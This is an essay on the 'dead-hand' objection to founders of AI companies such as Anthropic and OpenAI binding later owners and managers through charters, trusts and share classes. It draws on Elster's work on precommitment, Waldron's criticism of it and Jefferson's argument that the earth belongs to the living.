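# The dead-hand objection to founders binding the future owners and managers of AI firms

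## What founders' charters do at AI firms, and the objection to them

The founders of some companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) wrote a public mission into the companies' founding documents and gave people other than the investors the power to protect it. They meant these documents to restrain the companies' later owners and managers. The dead-hand objection is that founders have no right to do this, because people who are no longer involved should not control those who must now decide. Critics raised the same objection long before AI, against church lands, charitable endowments and national constitutions.

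### Charters and policies

A firm's charter is the set of founding documents that fix its purpose and distribute control over it. In American law, the main document is the certificate of incorporation, which founders file with a state to create the company. If the certificate gives trustees a role, the charter also includes the agreement that sets up their trust.

A policy is different because managers can rewrite it on their own authority, without a shareholder vote. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the words had no legal force, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The 2018 "OpenAI Charter" is also a policy in this sense. It declared that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes another of its clauses, on assisting other organisations with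 safety instead of racing them in the last stages of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). In 2026 the company published new principles, and index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* describes their line on competition as a 180-degree shift.

Charters can also change, but more people have to agree. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's business, directors must ordinarily propose an amendment to the certificate of incorporation and shareholders must approve it, though the certificate may include stricter requirements. Anthropic's earliest document, from 2021, committed it to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found that every later version up to 2024 has "for the long term benefit of humanity"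 instead.

The charter binds people who join later, even though they never signed it. Someone who buys a share gets only the votes that the certificate of incorporation attaches to it. The law and the certificate have already fixed a new director's duties. In this objection, "successors" are the owners, directors and managers who come after the founders and had no part in writing the charter.

Anthropic and OpenAI are the two leading examples of AI firms with founders' charters. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, can elect most of the board. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so the founders' successors now include members of the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) describes the offering as the biggest public stock offering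 ever.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation. It has special voting rights through which it appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains.

### The working parts

Directors of an ordinary corporation answer to its shareholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. Directors of a public benefit corporation, which is also a for-profit company, must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for investors, describes the duty in these terms. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase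 of Twitter. In an Associated Press report republished by Boston 25 News, he argues that Musk offered so much that the directors could hardly refuse, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. The wider duty would have given them grounds to hesitate. However, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that he knew of no way for the public to sue, so the public benefit form provides "a flexibility, not a mandate". OpenAI accepted a stricter term on safety and security. Its directors may not consider the shareholders' financial interests at all on those matters, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

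A corporation can issue several classes of shares, each with its own voting rights and claim on profits, so founders can sell most of a company and still control it. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Anthropic has five classes of shares.

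| Class at Anthropic | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the board | No |
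| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' share of the vote lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. The share held by the trust they created to watch over the mission has no expiry date, so it can continue after theirs ends.

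Guardians are people whom a firm's investors did not choose and who have the power to put its mission ahead of the investors' wishes. Anthropic's are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company picked the first trustees and that serving trustees appoint their successors, for one-year terms. The trust has no particular beneficiaries and serves a purpose that mirrors the company's. It does not run the company, and its main power is over who sits on the board. Of the seven directors, the trust elects three outright and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent to the appointment and to any removal. OpenAI's guardian is the Foundation. Transformer noted at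 the time of the restructuring that the Foundation's board and the board of the business were virtually identical, which makes it hard to see how one could guard the mission against the other.

Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than an ordinary decision. A charter can require a supermajority, meaning a share of the votes larger than one half, or a guardian's consent. It can also slow down people who want to change the rule. Once the founders' share at Anthropic is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and shareholders who want to replace most of the directors they elect will then need more than one annual election. Anthropic did not entrench its trust as strongly as it could have. When it set up the trust in 2023, it allowed large enough supermajorities of shareholders to change the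 trust without the trustees' agreement, because it regarded the whole arrangement as an experiment.

### Why founders want to bind successors

The founders fear that investors, or managers under pressure from investors, will trade safety for profit. Anthropic's argument starts from externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction to people who take no part in it. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain with a company over what it does to them. In its account of the trust, Anthropic predicts that AI may produce externalities of unprecedented size, up to "fundamental threats to humanity", and observes that laws and social norms have not caught up. The trust is meant for extreme events, such as a decision whether to test a new model for catastrophic risks or get it to market first. Anthropic does not claim that profit and public benefit conflict every day. Israel,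 describing the same choice to TIME from the inside, said that releasing the best model early is profitable, so each further week of safety testing costs the company money.

OpenAI's founders had a similar worry. The 2018 document expresses concern about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", and OpenAI later explained its cap on investors' returns as a way to avoid the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring, defended nonprofit control as a way to harness market forces without letting them overwhelm the charitable purpose. In its filings from 2016 to 2019, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* omits that phrase and states the mission as ensuring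 that AGI benefits all of humanity. This is the kind of change that founders with this worry would expect, though a change of wording proves little about conduct.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained how a company can come to put profit ahead of avoiding harm, and called the process amoral drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* (2025), applies the idea to AI firms. If a company gives up some profit to avoid doing harm, a bidder without such scruples can offer its shareholders a higher price. Each shareholder owns so little that one decision to sell will hardly affect the outcome, so even those who would prefer the company to avoid harm can sell without feeling responsible. Directors who foresee this keep their seats by adopting the harmful strategy before any bidder arrives. Many also believe that the law obliges them to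 maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen without a bidder. Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder can resist it with charter provisions, shares with unequal votes, or an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation.

Decent people in the successors' position would drift too, and so might the founders, so this mechanism doesn't require successors to be worse people than founders. Anthropic's prospectus also makes the more personal claim that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A successor could accept a rule against a temptation everybody faces but resent one that presumes the founders have better judgement.

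The *Harvard Law Review* chapter doubts that these charters restrain the right people. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after pressure from Microsoft, a major investor and supplier, and from employees who held valuable equity. If staff and suppliers are the main source of drift, a charter can take away ordinary shareholders' say without reducing that drift.

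### The dead hand

"Dead hand" translates *mortmain*, medieval English lawyers' term for land held by the church. A feudal lord collected dues when a tenant died and the heir took over, and he could recover the land if there was no heir. Because a monastery never died, the lord lost those dues for good once it acquired a piece of land, and the land seldom changed hands again. Edward I's Statute of Mortmain of 1279 therefore forbade such transfers. The dead hand originally belonged to an owner that could not die. Later critics of endowments applied the image to dead donors, whose instructions went on governing property long after anyone could ask them to reconsider. A founder's charter invites both comparisons, since the corporation has no natural lifespan and the instructions can outlast the people who wrote them.

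Much of the present criticism of Anthropic is about the control its living founders hold. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders will have "zero voice" and must trust seven people to do right by humanity. The founders can still answer that complaint or change their minds. The dead-hand objection is about what remains after they have gone. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely and the trust to take over once enough of them leave. From then on, the charter will bind people who did not write it and who have nobody to renegotiate it with.

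In numbered form the objection runs as follows.

1. A charter binds mainly people other than its authors.
2. Nobody may bind those who come after without their consent.
3. The successors have not consented.
4. So the charter lacks authority over them unless they can revoke it.

Authority here means a moral claim to obedience. Courts will enforce a valid certificate of incorporation whether or not it has that authority. The dispute is over whether successors do wrong by using every lawful means to get rid of it.

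Whether a charter binds mainly other people is partly a question of fact, and the answer can change over time. Founders who distrust their own future judgement may restrict themselves. Theorists call this precommitment, and it imposes nothing on anyone else. Anthropic's founders currently work under the trust, so the charter binds them too, but it will bind fewer of them as they leave. The political theorist Jon Elster came to think that constitutions mostly bind others, and premise 1 applies his view to firms.

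The objection's moral force comes from premise 2, which descends from Thomas Jefferson's claim that the dead have no power over the living. Applied without limits, the premise seems to make wills and long-term public debt illegitimate as well as charters, so anyone who relies on it has to say where it stops applying. A defender of founders can reply that nobody was ever entitled to an unrestricted company. The public's interests also matter, because the public did not consent to the risks that a successor might take in its name.

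The claim that successors have not consented looks doubtful for people who bought shares after reading the terms. Anthropic told buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes, and they still bought it. But a saver whose pension fund holds the stock has not read the terms, and even a careful buyer may not have agreed to whatever they turn out to require in thirty years.

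The "unless" in the conclusion does not follow from the premises. It requires the further idea that people who could end a rule but leave it in place have in some sense adopted it. That raises the question of who must be able to end it, and how easily. If repealing a charter takes three quarters of the votes and only two thirds want it gone, the two thirds still live under a rule they reject. The power to end a rule may also belong to someone other than the people it restrains. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the nonprofit keeps control of OpenAI's business as long as it holds a special class of stock, and that condition does not depend on what the investors want.

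Supporters of firm charters make the opposite complaint, that a charter does not restrain people who can revoke it. The shareholders in Hart and Zingales's story would sell to the unscrupulous bidder because one sale hardly matters, and they could vote for repeal because one vote hardly matters either. A charter that is easy to revoke therefore protects the mission only against people who had no wish to abandon it, but making revocation nearly impossible exposes the charter to the dead-hand objection. A waiting period, or a vote by people with no money at stake, might stop a hasty repeal and still leave the final decision to the living, but people dispute whether either would hold when a great deal of profit depended on the result.

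## Elster's change of view: from binding oneself to binding others

The claim that a charter binds mainly people other than its authors goes back to Jon Elster, who had earlier suggested almost the opposite. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he studied how people protect themselves against their own weakness of will, and he thought some political institutions might do the same for a whole society. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he gave up most of the idea that a society binds itself through its constitution.

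### Tied to the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song drives sailors to their deaths. He has his crew stop their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to untie him. He needs the ropes because he is not perfectly rational, but he is not merely passive either, since he thinks to use them. Elster described this predicament as "being weak and knowing it" and called the remedy self-binding, or precommitment.

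In place of a definition Elster gave five criteria, which Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, sets out one by one.

1. A person makes one decision now in order to make another decision more likely later. A smoker who stops buying cigarettes so that he will have none tomorrow binds himself. A smoker who leaves her packet at home by accident does not, even if she smokes just as little.
2. The act must take away some later option. A wine lover who lays down a bottle to age gives up a drink today but can still open it whenever he likes, so he has not bound himself. A patient who asks the pharmacist to hand over a few pills at a time can no longer take them all at once.
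3. The decision must set off some process in the outside world, because a private resolution to be strong is only a decision to decide. A clinic in Denver let cocaine addicts deposit a letter confessing their drug use, which it would post if a random test found cocaine. One doctor addressed his to the state board that could revoke his licence.
4. Binding oneself must be easier than resisting the temptation would be. A cashier on her way to a party where she would smoke crack gave a friend the money she needed for rent and food, with orders not to return it before Monday however much she begged. She could manage that on a Friday afternoon, and probably could not have kept the money in her purse all night.
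5. Binding oneself means doing something, and merely leaving things as they are does not count. A grown man who has never broken with his parents' teaching has not bound himself to it. In Elster's view, a person's reluctance to leave a situation is no evidence that he would have chosen to enter it.

The criterion about lost options can be read strictly or loosely. On Rothwell's strict reading, a person who could still do the forbidden thing has not bound himself, so a charter that shareholders can amend would not qualify. But Elster also counted telling one's friends that one is giving up smoking, which removes only the option of smoking without sarcastic comments. On this looser reading, a supermajority rule does bind, because it removes the option of easy repeal. Under the last criterion, successors who inherit a charter and leave it alone have not bound themselves in Elster's sense, whatever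 else their inaction may show.

The earliest comparison between Ulysses and governments that Elster knew of is from the seventeenth century, when Spinoza wrote that kings who tell their judges to disregard any later unlawful command from the throne are behaving like Ulysses with his crew. In the 1979 book that made self-binding famous, Elster suggested that regular elections could be the electorate's way of "protecting itself against its own impulsiveness", since voters who could recall their representatives at any moment would keep changing course. He had doubts even then, and the book already contains the moral half of the dead-hand objection. Each generation, he observed, wants to bind its successors without being bound by its predecessors, and he concluded that it has no right to bind them and no duty to be bound.

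### Why Elster withdrew the comparison

Elster credits part of his change of mind to his friend and mentor Jens Arup Seip, a Norwegian historian. Seip told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. In *Ulises revisitado*, the Spanish version of an essay on the same subject, Elster calls this claim very extreme, but probably closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He accepts it as a strong tendency with exceptions.

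Elster's first difficulty is with the "self" that is supposed to do the binding. A person may want incompatible things, but some part of him can plan ahead and restrain the rest. A society has no such part. Elster wrote that it has "neither an ego nor an id", only groups, none of which has a built-in claim to represent the general interest. Suppose 51% of a constitutional assembly favours strong property rights and expects to lose its majority soon. It can use its 51% to write those rights into the constitution and require 67% to remove them. Elster refuses to call this self-binding, because the majority has bound the minority and, if opinion moves as it expects, a future majority too.

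Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, argues that the main flaw in the Ulysses analogy comes earlier. Ulysses already commanded an obedient crew when he ordered it to bind him, whereas a scattered population needs rules for making decisions before it can order anything, including its own restraint.

People who write constitutions also often restrain their rivals. In 1789 Louis XVI twice moved troops in ways that threatened the French constituent assembly, so the constitution of 1791 forbade him to bring any within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its request or consent. The king had no part in writing that clause. Other constitution-writers aimed to restrain people who did not yet have a vote. Elster cites a historian's judgement that the American framers, expecting that most voters would eventually own no property, protected property by making their system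 hard to change.

A society that tries to bind itself has few outside enforcers. A man who inherits a fortune and fears he will squander it can buy a certificate that the bank will not cash for a year, and he does not control the bank. A society can turn only to bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, which can penalize it for breaking a commitment but cannot stop it from doing so. Citizens can amend a constitution, and if enough of them agree they can ignore it. Very tight restraints may provoke them to do so. Elster quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped to draft the French constitution of 1848 and thought one should treat the French like lunatics whom one avoids tying up for fear that the restraint will enrage them.

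Elster also admitted that he had mistaken an effect for evidence of a purpose. Regular elections may well protect voters from their own impulses, but that does not show that anyone introduced them for that purpose. "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind", he wrote. If voters cannot recall their representatives at will, it is more likely because politicians preferred it that way. Likewise, a clause that happens to restrain a firm's founders is weak evidence that they wanted restraint. Their stated reasons or the alternatives they rejected would be better evidence.

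Elster still accepts some cases as self-binding. One is the assembly that wrote Hungary's new constitution in 1989 and 1990, which deliberately bound itself by creating a court with the power to strike down parliament's own laws. Romania's assembly, a year later, kept a way for parliament to override its court. Elster (2006), in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, adds that a legislature that writes the rules for later legislatures can bind itself in a loose sense, because the institution continues. A convention that disbands after writing a constitution can't bind itself, because it no longer exists.

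A firm's founders resemble the legislature while they stay and the disbanded convention once they have left. Otherwise, a firm fits the story of Ulysses better than a nation does, because a handful of founders can be unanimous, as a population never is, and courts outside the firm can enforce the restraint. Elster's doubt whether constitutions bind anyone therefore has less force against charters. That helps founders who want the mission to last, but it also makes their successors' complaint more serious, since they would have no reason to complain about a restraint that didn't work.

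### Waldron: disagreement is not weakness

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron attacked the comparison on different grounds. In *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) and a later book, he questioned whether constitutional limits on legislatures are self-binding at all. Kis's *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009) sets out Waldron's case in detail before answering it.

Ulysses' crew should plainly obey the orders he gave before reaching the Sirens, because he was lucid then and is mad once he can hear them. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks his students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. Waldron argues that politics has no equivalent of this madness. Citizens disagree in good faith about rights and justice, even when they are perfectly calm. If a majority now holds a different opinion from the majority when the constitution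 was written, nobody has a reason to call the older opinion the community's real will and the newer one a lapse. Panics do happen, but they pass, and Waldron thinks a compulsory delay would deal with them without taking the final decision away from the majority.

The founders of AI firms can answer that they do foresee something like the Sirens, namely profit, and sometimes they will be right. A chief executive who cuts short the safety tests on a new model because a rival is about to release one is giving in to the temptation they predicted. Another may have studied years of results and concluded, perhaps correctly, that the tests catch nothing and that the staff would do more good elsewhere. A clause requiring the tests stops both of them, and the founders, writing it years earlier, had no way to exempt the second without giving the first an excuse. Waldron's criticism means that founders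 cannot assume that everyone who wants to be rid of such a clause is giving in to temptation, though it does not show that the clauses are useless.

His other objection is that the people who enforce a constraint may have to use their own judgment. Ulysses's sailors had one simple order to follow, but judges who apply a bill of rights have to interpret abstract phrases, so the decision becomes theirs and not that of the people who appointed them. Waldron doubted that even a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend fits Elster's criteria, because the friend has to judge at midnight whether to keep them. Rothwell finds this odd, since the drinker wanted to give up control for the evening. She is right about the drinker, who asked for one definite thing and will have his keys back in the morning. But Anthropic's trustees are much less like Ulysses's sailors than the friend is, because they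 have to work out what the long-term benefit of humanity requires, in cases the founders could not describe, for as long as the trust lasts.

Kis accepts that political communities differ from Ulysses in both these ways and still defends precommitment. He argues that even people with no weakness of will can have good reason to bind themselves to a decision procedure if it is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions. At a firm, the argument would be that directors with no money at stake judge safety more reliably than directors whose wealth is in the shares, even when all of them are sincere. This is a better defence than the appeal to weakness because it doesn't accuse anyone of being weak-willed. But it depends on evidence, which successors may read differently. It also depends on those who delegate a decision keeping some control over the people they delegate it to,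 and founders who have left the firm have no such control.

### Three relations in one charter

The political scientist Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca, in *Institutional commitments and democracy* (1997), distinguishes two kinds of commitment that Elster and Seip conflated. A commitment is reflexive when people commit themselves and transitive when they commit somebody else. Many commitments are both. When Hernán Cortés sank his ships in Mexico, he made retreat impossible for both his men and himself. Sánchez-Cuenca regards a wholly transitive commitment as simply an exercise of power.

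He also distinguishes being stuck with a rule from being subject to it. Suppose a government writes a ban on Sunday shopping into the constitution. It has made the rule hard for itself to repeal, but it runs no shops, so the ban restrains only other people. A constitutional ban on subsidies to state companies would also restrain the government, because it pays those subsidies. Likewise, a founder who makes a charter clause hard to amend has restrained himself only if the clause forbids something he would otherwise have been in a position to do.

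Applied to a firm, these distinctions give three relations, and a single clause can contain them all.

The story of Ulysses fits best when founders restrain their own later selves, although weakness is not the only motive for doing so. Holmes points out that a government that binds itself to repay its debts can borrow more cheaply. Similarly, founders who give up the freedom to cut safety tests may find it easier to recruit people who care about them. Self-restraint becomes harder to justify when the later self has changed for good. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit great estates and means to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Elster mentions this example but sets it aside because he sees nothing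 similar in constitutions. Founders' charters, however, look quite similar. A founder who expects great wealth to change his values, and gives others a veto over what he may later want, is doing what the nobleman did, and if he later objects, he is objecting to his own decision.

Founders may also restrain their current investors and colleagues. This is much closer to the French assembly restraining its king, except that an investor can refuse to put in money and a colleague can refuse the job. The two sides can negotiate directly, and each has something the other wants. An investor who thinks the terms unfair can complain of hard bargaining or concealment, but not that the people who set the terms are unavailable to negotiate with.

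Finally, founders may restrain successors who were not present when the rule was made and who arrive after the founders have left. By then, the founders no longer bear the rule's burdens and have no vote to change it.

### One charter over time

A hypothetical company has six founders. Each holds 10% of the votes, and investors and early employees hold the other 40%. The charter forbids releasing a new model before outside testers have examined it. Removing that clause requires 75% of the votes, while an ordinary amendment requires only a majority.

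| Stage | Founders' votes | Other votes | What repeal takes if all the others want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six founders run the firm | 60% | 40% | Four founders |
| Three have left and sold their shares | 30% | 70% | One founder |
| All six have left and sold their shares | None | 100% | Nothing more |

At first the clause restrains the founders who wrote it. They run the company and would profit from an early release, and without the 75% requirement the six of them could vote the clause away on their own. Now they need another 15% from the investors. The requirement also restrains the investors, who could have removed the clause under an ordinary majority with the help of two founders and now need four. So the charter combines self-binding with restraint of other people, and the two groups can still renegotiate it together whenever they like.

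After three founders have gone, new shareholders and probably some new managers live under a clause they did not write. Suppose that everyone except the three remaining founders wants to repeal it. They have 70% of the votes and lose, although one founder's vote would be enough to change the result. They have good reason to be annoyed. Their complaint is that three colleagues have more power than their shares would ordinarily give them, and that nobody can vote to take it away. This isn't rule by the dead, because the clause survives through the support of three people who are still there and have to live with the results. Critics have long made the same complaint, about privilege and accountability, against founders of every kind of company, and it also applies to the present dispute over the special share held by Anthropic's founders. A founder in office can respond by giving reasons, changing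 his mind or giving up the power.

None of those answers is available once all six have left. If 70% of the votes now favour repeal and 30% oppose it, the clause survives, and nobody subject to it helped write it. The dead-hand objection applies here whether the founders are dead or retired, because what matters is that they no longer take part. But the clause also depends on the living shareholders who hold the 30%, and it would be repealed if they changed their minds. The founders still control only how the votes count, which lets 30% defeat 70%. They would have more control if the charter allowed no repeal at all.

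When the founders leave, the moral position changes even though the charter does not. A charter that at first mostly restrained the founders themselves can end up restraining only other people, and the founders' sincerity in adopting it does not justify that. Waldron made a related point about democracy, that an undemocratic policy does not become democratic because a people voted for it, which González-Ricoy (2013) tries to answer in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*. Similarly, the founders' willingness to live under a rule shows something about them, but very little about whether others should have to.

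### Is it an objection at all?

So far Elster has only described whom a rule binds. A rule can bind other people without being wrong, as most laws do. Legislators set speed limits mainly to restrain other people's driving. When the French assembly kept the king's regiments away, it bound only him, and it is hard to feel that he was wronged. If binding others were enough to make a charter wrong, nearly every statute would be wrong too.

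Rothwell goes further and denies that binding others is a problem. She argues that theorists on both sides have assumed that people must choose their commitments, when people are often committed to things they never chose. She grants that constitutional precommitment is undemocratic, and adds that this is the point of a constitution. She may well be right about the concept of commitment, but her analysis doesn't settle whether a successor who is "committed" to a charter in her sense does wrong by trying to get rid of it.

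Elster's change of view removes the founders' excuse that a charter is self-restraint. A person needs nobody's permission to tie his own hands, but founders whose charter restrains other people have to justify it in some other way, as legislators do. They can point to the danger to the public, much as legislators defend a speed limit by pointing to the danger to pedestrians. If the danger is real, that is a strong justification, but a successor can reasonably ask whether the danger is still there.

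The majority that passed the speed limit can be overruled by another majority of the same size. Elster notes that nearly everywhere constitutions are harder to amend than ordinary laws, yet assemblies usually adopt them by simple majority. Founders are often in an even better position, since they can write the first charter before anyone else has a vote. The successors' complaint therefore has to be that the founders needed fewer votes to make the rule than the successors need to end it, not simply that somebody else made it. Whether that is an injustice depends on what one generation may require of the next.

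## Jefferson's argument against rule by the dead, and the replies

Thomas Jefferson held that one generation may require nothing of the next. He explained why to his friend James Madison, a member of the first Congress under the new American constitution, while serving as American envoy in Paris during the first summer of the French Revolution. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, dated 6 September 1789, he wrote that nobody on either side of the Atlantic seemed to have asked whether one generation "has a right to bind another". This was not quite true, since *Jefferson and Madison on the right of succeeding generations* (lamescholar, 2024) reproduces an editor's note recording that Jefferson himself had earlier urged the Marquis de Lafayette to put the principle into his draft of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man. The historian Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs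 in Usufruct to the Living*, calls much of the letter commonplace, since writers on natural law had long taught that the earth was the common stock of mankind. Jefferson took this idea much further, to the point of setting a date on which every law would lapse.

### From one person's debts to a nation's laws

Jefferson's argument starts from property. He thought it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" and that the dead have neither powers nor rights over it. The Constitutional Law Foundation, in *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, traces usufruct to Roman law and defines it as the right to use a thing and take its profits without damaging it. Someone with the usufruct of an orchard may sell the apples but may not cut down the trees for timber.

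Jefferson first considered a single landowner. When the owner dies, his land returns to society, whose laws may pass it to his widow, his child or his creditor. Whoever receives it holds it under those laws, not by natural right. So the owner has no natural right to burden the land, or its next occupants, with his debts. If he had one, he could spend several generations' income from the land in his own lifetime, and the land would in effect belong to the dead.

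Jefferson then moved from the individual to the whole society, whose rights "can be no more than the sum of the rights of individuals". If no member can leave his debts to his successors, a generation can't either. Heirs do usually pay their father's debts, but only because their society makes payment a condition of inheriting. Jefferson thought his conclusion was even stronger for successive generations, because nobody is above them to impose such a condition. Like independent nations, they have "no umpire but the law of nature".

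In one of Jefferson's examples, Louis XV's generation borrows from the moneylenders of Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", paying no interest for 19 years and 12⅝% a year for ever afterwards. Jefferson explained the rate in a footnote. At 5% compound interest, £100 grows in 19 years to about £252 14s, and 5% of that is a little over £12 12s. The lenders therefore lose nothing by waiting, the borrowers pay nothing, and the whole cost falls on people who had no part in the bargain. Jefferson denied that those people would owe anything.

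Jefferson then extended his argument from debts to laws. He argued that the living are masters of their own persons as well as of the earth, and that governments deal only with persons and property. So a constitution lasts only as long as the people whose will created it, and enforcing it any longer is "an act of force and not of right".

Jefferson's argument is weakest in its step from individuals to societies. A society that outlives all its members can make longer-term promises than any one of them could, and its lenders know this. Elster's point that a society has no single self also applies here.

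A firm resembles Jefferson's landowner more than his nation, because it has an authority above it. New shareholders acquire their shares under the law of a state, which attaches the charter's terms to the shares, much as it might attach a father's debts to his estate. Jefferson called the heir's duty to pay "municipal only, not moral", meaning that it came from the law of the place. On this view the founders have no natural right to bind anybody, but living legislators may choose to enforce the founders' terms, so the charter depends on what those legislators want. Jefferson allowed such an arrangement to last only for the time of the legislature that authorised it.

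Usufruct also limits what the living may do. The Constitutional Law Foundation reads the letter as an argument for stewardship, in which each generation must hand on its natural estate undiminished. That reading goes somewhat beyond the text, because Jefferson also wrote that the living may manage the earth "as they please, during their usufruct", and he never listed what would count as damage. Still, his premise gives nobody a right to ruin what others will need. A successor who quotes Jefferson to strike out a safety clause can't consistently claim a right to endanger later generations.

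### Nineteen years

Jefferson still had to say when a generation ends. He first supposed that everyone in a generation is born on the same day, comes of age at 21 and dies 34 years later. At 21 these people may bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for one. Real generations overlap, so he proposed that a debt or a law should expire once most of the adults who were alive when it was made have died. To find out how long that takes, he used the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths by age, and imagined a society in which that many people are born every year and die at the ages in the table.

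| Quantity in Jefferson's model society | Figure |
|---|---|
| Births each year | 23,994 |
| People of all ages | 617,703 |
| Time until half of them are dead | 24 years 8 months |
| People who reach 21 each year | 10,675 |
| People over 21 | 348,417 |
| Time until half of those adults are dead | 18 years 8 months |

He rounded the last figure, 18 years and 8 months, to 19 years. It is easy to check because the model population never grows or shrinks. About 199,000 people come of age in that time. For newcomers to make up half of the 348,417 adults, about 174,000 of them must still be alive. Roughly one in eight must therefore have died, which is believable for young adults at the time. After that, most of the people living under a law had no part in making it.

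Jefferson's rule protects the living as a majority but does little for them individually. A man who turns 21 the day after the vote spends nearly 19 years under a law he had no say in. After ten years, more than a quarter of adults are in his position. Jefferson believed that a living majority should not have to obey a dead one. Since he accepted that newcomers would be bound in this way, he did not hold the second premise of the dead-hand objection, that nobody may ever bind newcomers without their consent.

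By Jefferson's measure, a charter could expire much sooner at a firm, because shareholders leave by selling as well as by dying. In the hypothetical company with six founders, three leave and sell 30% of the votes. If half of the remaining investors' 40% has also changed hands, people who had no say in the charter hold half the votes while three of the founders who wrote it still work at the company.

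### Why he thought repeal was not enough

Jefferson foresaw the obvious reply that a law with no expiry date leaves later generations as free as one that lapses after 19 years, because they can repeal any law they dislike. He had two answers.

One of Jefferson's answers to the reply that the living can repeal old laws was that it "admits the right, in proposing an equivalent". Someone who offers the living a power of repeal in place of expiry has already accepted that they are entitled to be free of old laws. This has some force as a debating point, though a defender of the reply could say that the right was never more than a power of repeal.

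His other, more important answer was that no form of government lets a majority always get its way "fairly and without impediment". If one did, he conceded, repeal would be as good as expiry. But the people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and various checks stand in the way of every proposal. Factions take over the public councils, bribes corrupt them, and private interests lead representatives to neglect the people they represent. Jefferson concluded that a law with an expiry date is much easier to manage than one that people have to repeal.

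The obstacles matter because repeal requires a clause's opponents to gather enough votes, while expiry requires its supporters to do so. Suppose a company has 100 votes, and the holders of 55 oppose a clause in the charter while the holders of 45 support it. One fifth of the votes on each side are never cast. If repeal needs more than half of all 100 votes, it gets only 44 and the clause stays. If the clause instead lapses unless more than half of all votes renew it, renewal gets only 36 and the clause lapses. Opinions and turnout are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the default.

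Revocability alone therefore does not meet Jefferson's demand. Even a charter that a bare majority could amend would fall short, because that majority would still have to overcome every obstacle he listed. A supermajority requirement is worse, because it deliberately adds an impediment to the ones he blamed on corruption and bad design. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless the people then in charge renew it, would satisfy him if the date came soon enough and a majority of the living could freely decide on renewal. At Anthropic, the founders' controlling share lapses after enough of them have left, so it comes closer to his principle than the trust's share, which has no expiry date. Critics who say that a charter lacks authority unless the founders' successors can revoke it are asking for less than Jefferson did, so they need a different argument for requiring only revocability.

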